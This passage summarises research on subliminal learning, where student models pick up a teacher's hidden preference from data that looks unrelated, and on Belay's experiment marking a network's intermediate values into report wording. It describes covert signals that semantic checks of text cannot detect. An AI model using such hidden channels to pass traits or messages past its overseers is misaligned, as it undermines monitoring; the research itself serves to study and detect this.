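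Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues tested this prediction in 2026 using existing pairs of better and worse replies instead of text written by a teacher. They selected the pairs where a system message most increased a model's preference for the better reply. Students trained on these pairs showed the behaviour described in the message, although the replies seemed unrelated to it. Hu and colleagues confirmed that the effect also occurs in students built from other models.

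Transfer between models would make sense if different models share much of this linear structure, and Golowich and colleagues found evidence that they do. But the replies are ordinary prose, so they may also contain faint hints that any model could learn from. Feng and colleagues report that in a similar experiment, where teachers answered ordinary questions, people and models could often identify the preference from the answers. The linear account is plausible, but the approximation is rough, and these results don't rule out that such hints explain the transfer.

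### How robust is the effect?

Most of these experiments fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and adds a small correction of limited rank. Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artefact of this method, because in their tests it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

Feng and colleagues dispute this. They found that the effect was strongest at the lowest LoRA rank once they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But penalties that keep the student close to its original parameters also strengthened the effect at high ranks, and full fine-tuning transmitted the preference when the student had far more data.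 The cause therefore seems to be limits on how freely the student can change, rather than LoRA itself.

Other studies also found the effect under full fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) produced it by giving the teacher a trained vector instead of a message. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students of a teacher that favored cats generated more images of cats after training only on numbers.

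Nief and colleagues also found that the preference can depend on the student's system message. Students fine-tuned with a message that called them ChatGPT favoured wolves up to 97.9% of the time when tested with that message, but only 0.9% of the time with Qwen's usual one. A test with a different message could therefore miss the preference.

### A mark built in on purpose

Subliminal learning reveals a model's lasting preference through thousands of samples, but it doesn't show which steps the model took to reach a particular answer. In *Towards Computational Provenance*, Belay (2026) asked whether a text could carry evidence of those steps, and built two small networks, one of them a transformer, to test it.

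Each network receives four numbers from 0 to 15 and computes two intermediate values before its answer:

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

answer = z₃ mod 8

Here "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), z₂ is 4, z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. Belay then reran this input with z₂ replaced by 12. This changed z₃ to 13, but the answer was still 5, so the answer doesn't show which path the network took.

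Separate software recorded the value of z₂ and used it to make some synonyms slightly more likely in a short report on the calculation. The reported figures stayed the same. A detector given the word preferences identified the correct z₂ for both runs in all 128 matched pairs, and again in 128 pairs that Belay had set aside before training. Both results held for both networks.

The experiment depended on networks that had to pass through z₂ and were trained to compute it, and on software outside the networks that put the mark into the text. Belay also trained three transformers to give only the answer, with no required intermediate values. They answered every test question correctly, but simple probes at 20 places in one of them identified z₂ at most 24% of the time, where chance is about 6%. That was below the standard Belay had set in advance, so there was no clear internal value to link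 to a mark. The result shows that engineers can make text carry evidence of a computation, but it doesn't show that ordinary text carries such evidence.

A true explanation may therefore retain almost nothing of a model's internal states. Text can also retain a trace of those states without describing them, as when a model that loves owls generates numbers that carry a trace of that preference. Checking what a text means can't rule out such traces, and finding them is no reason to trust the model's explanations.
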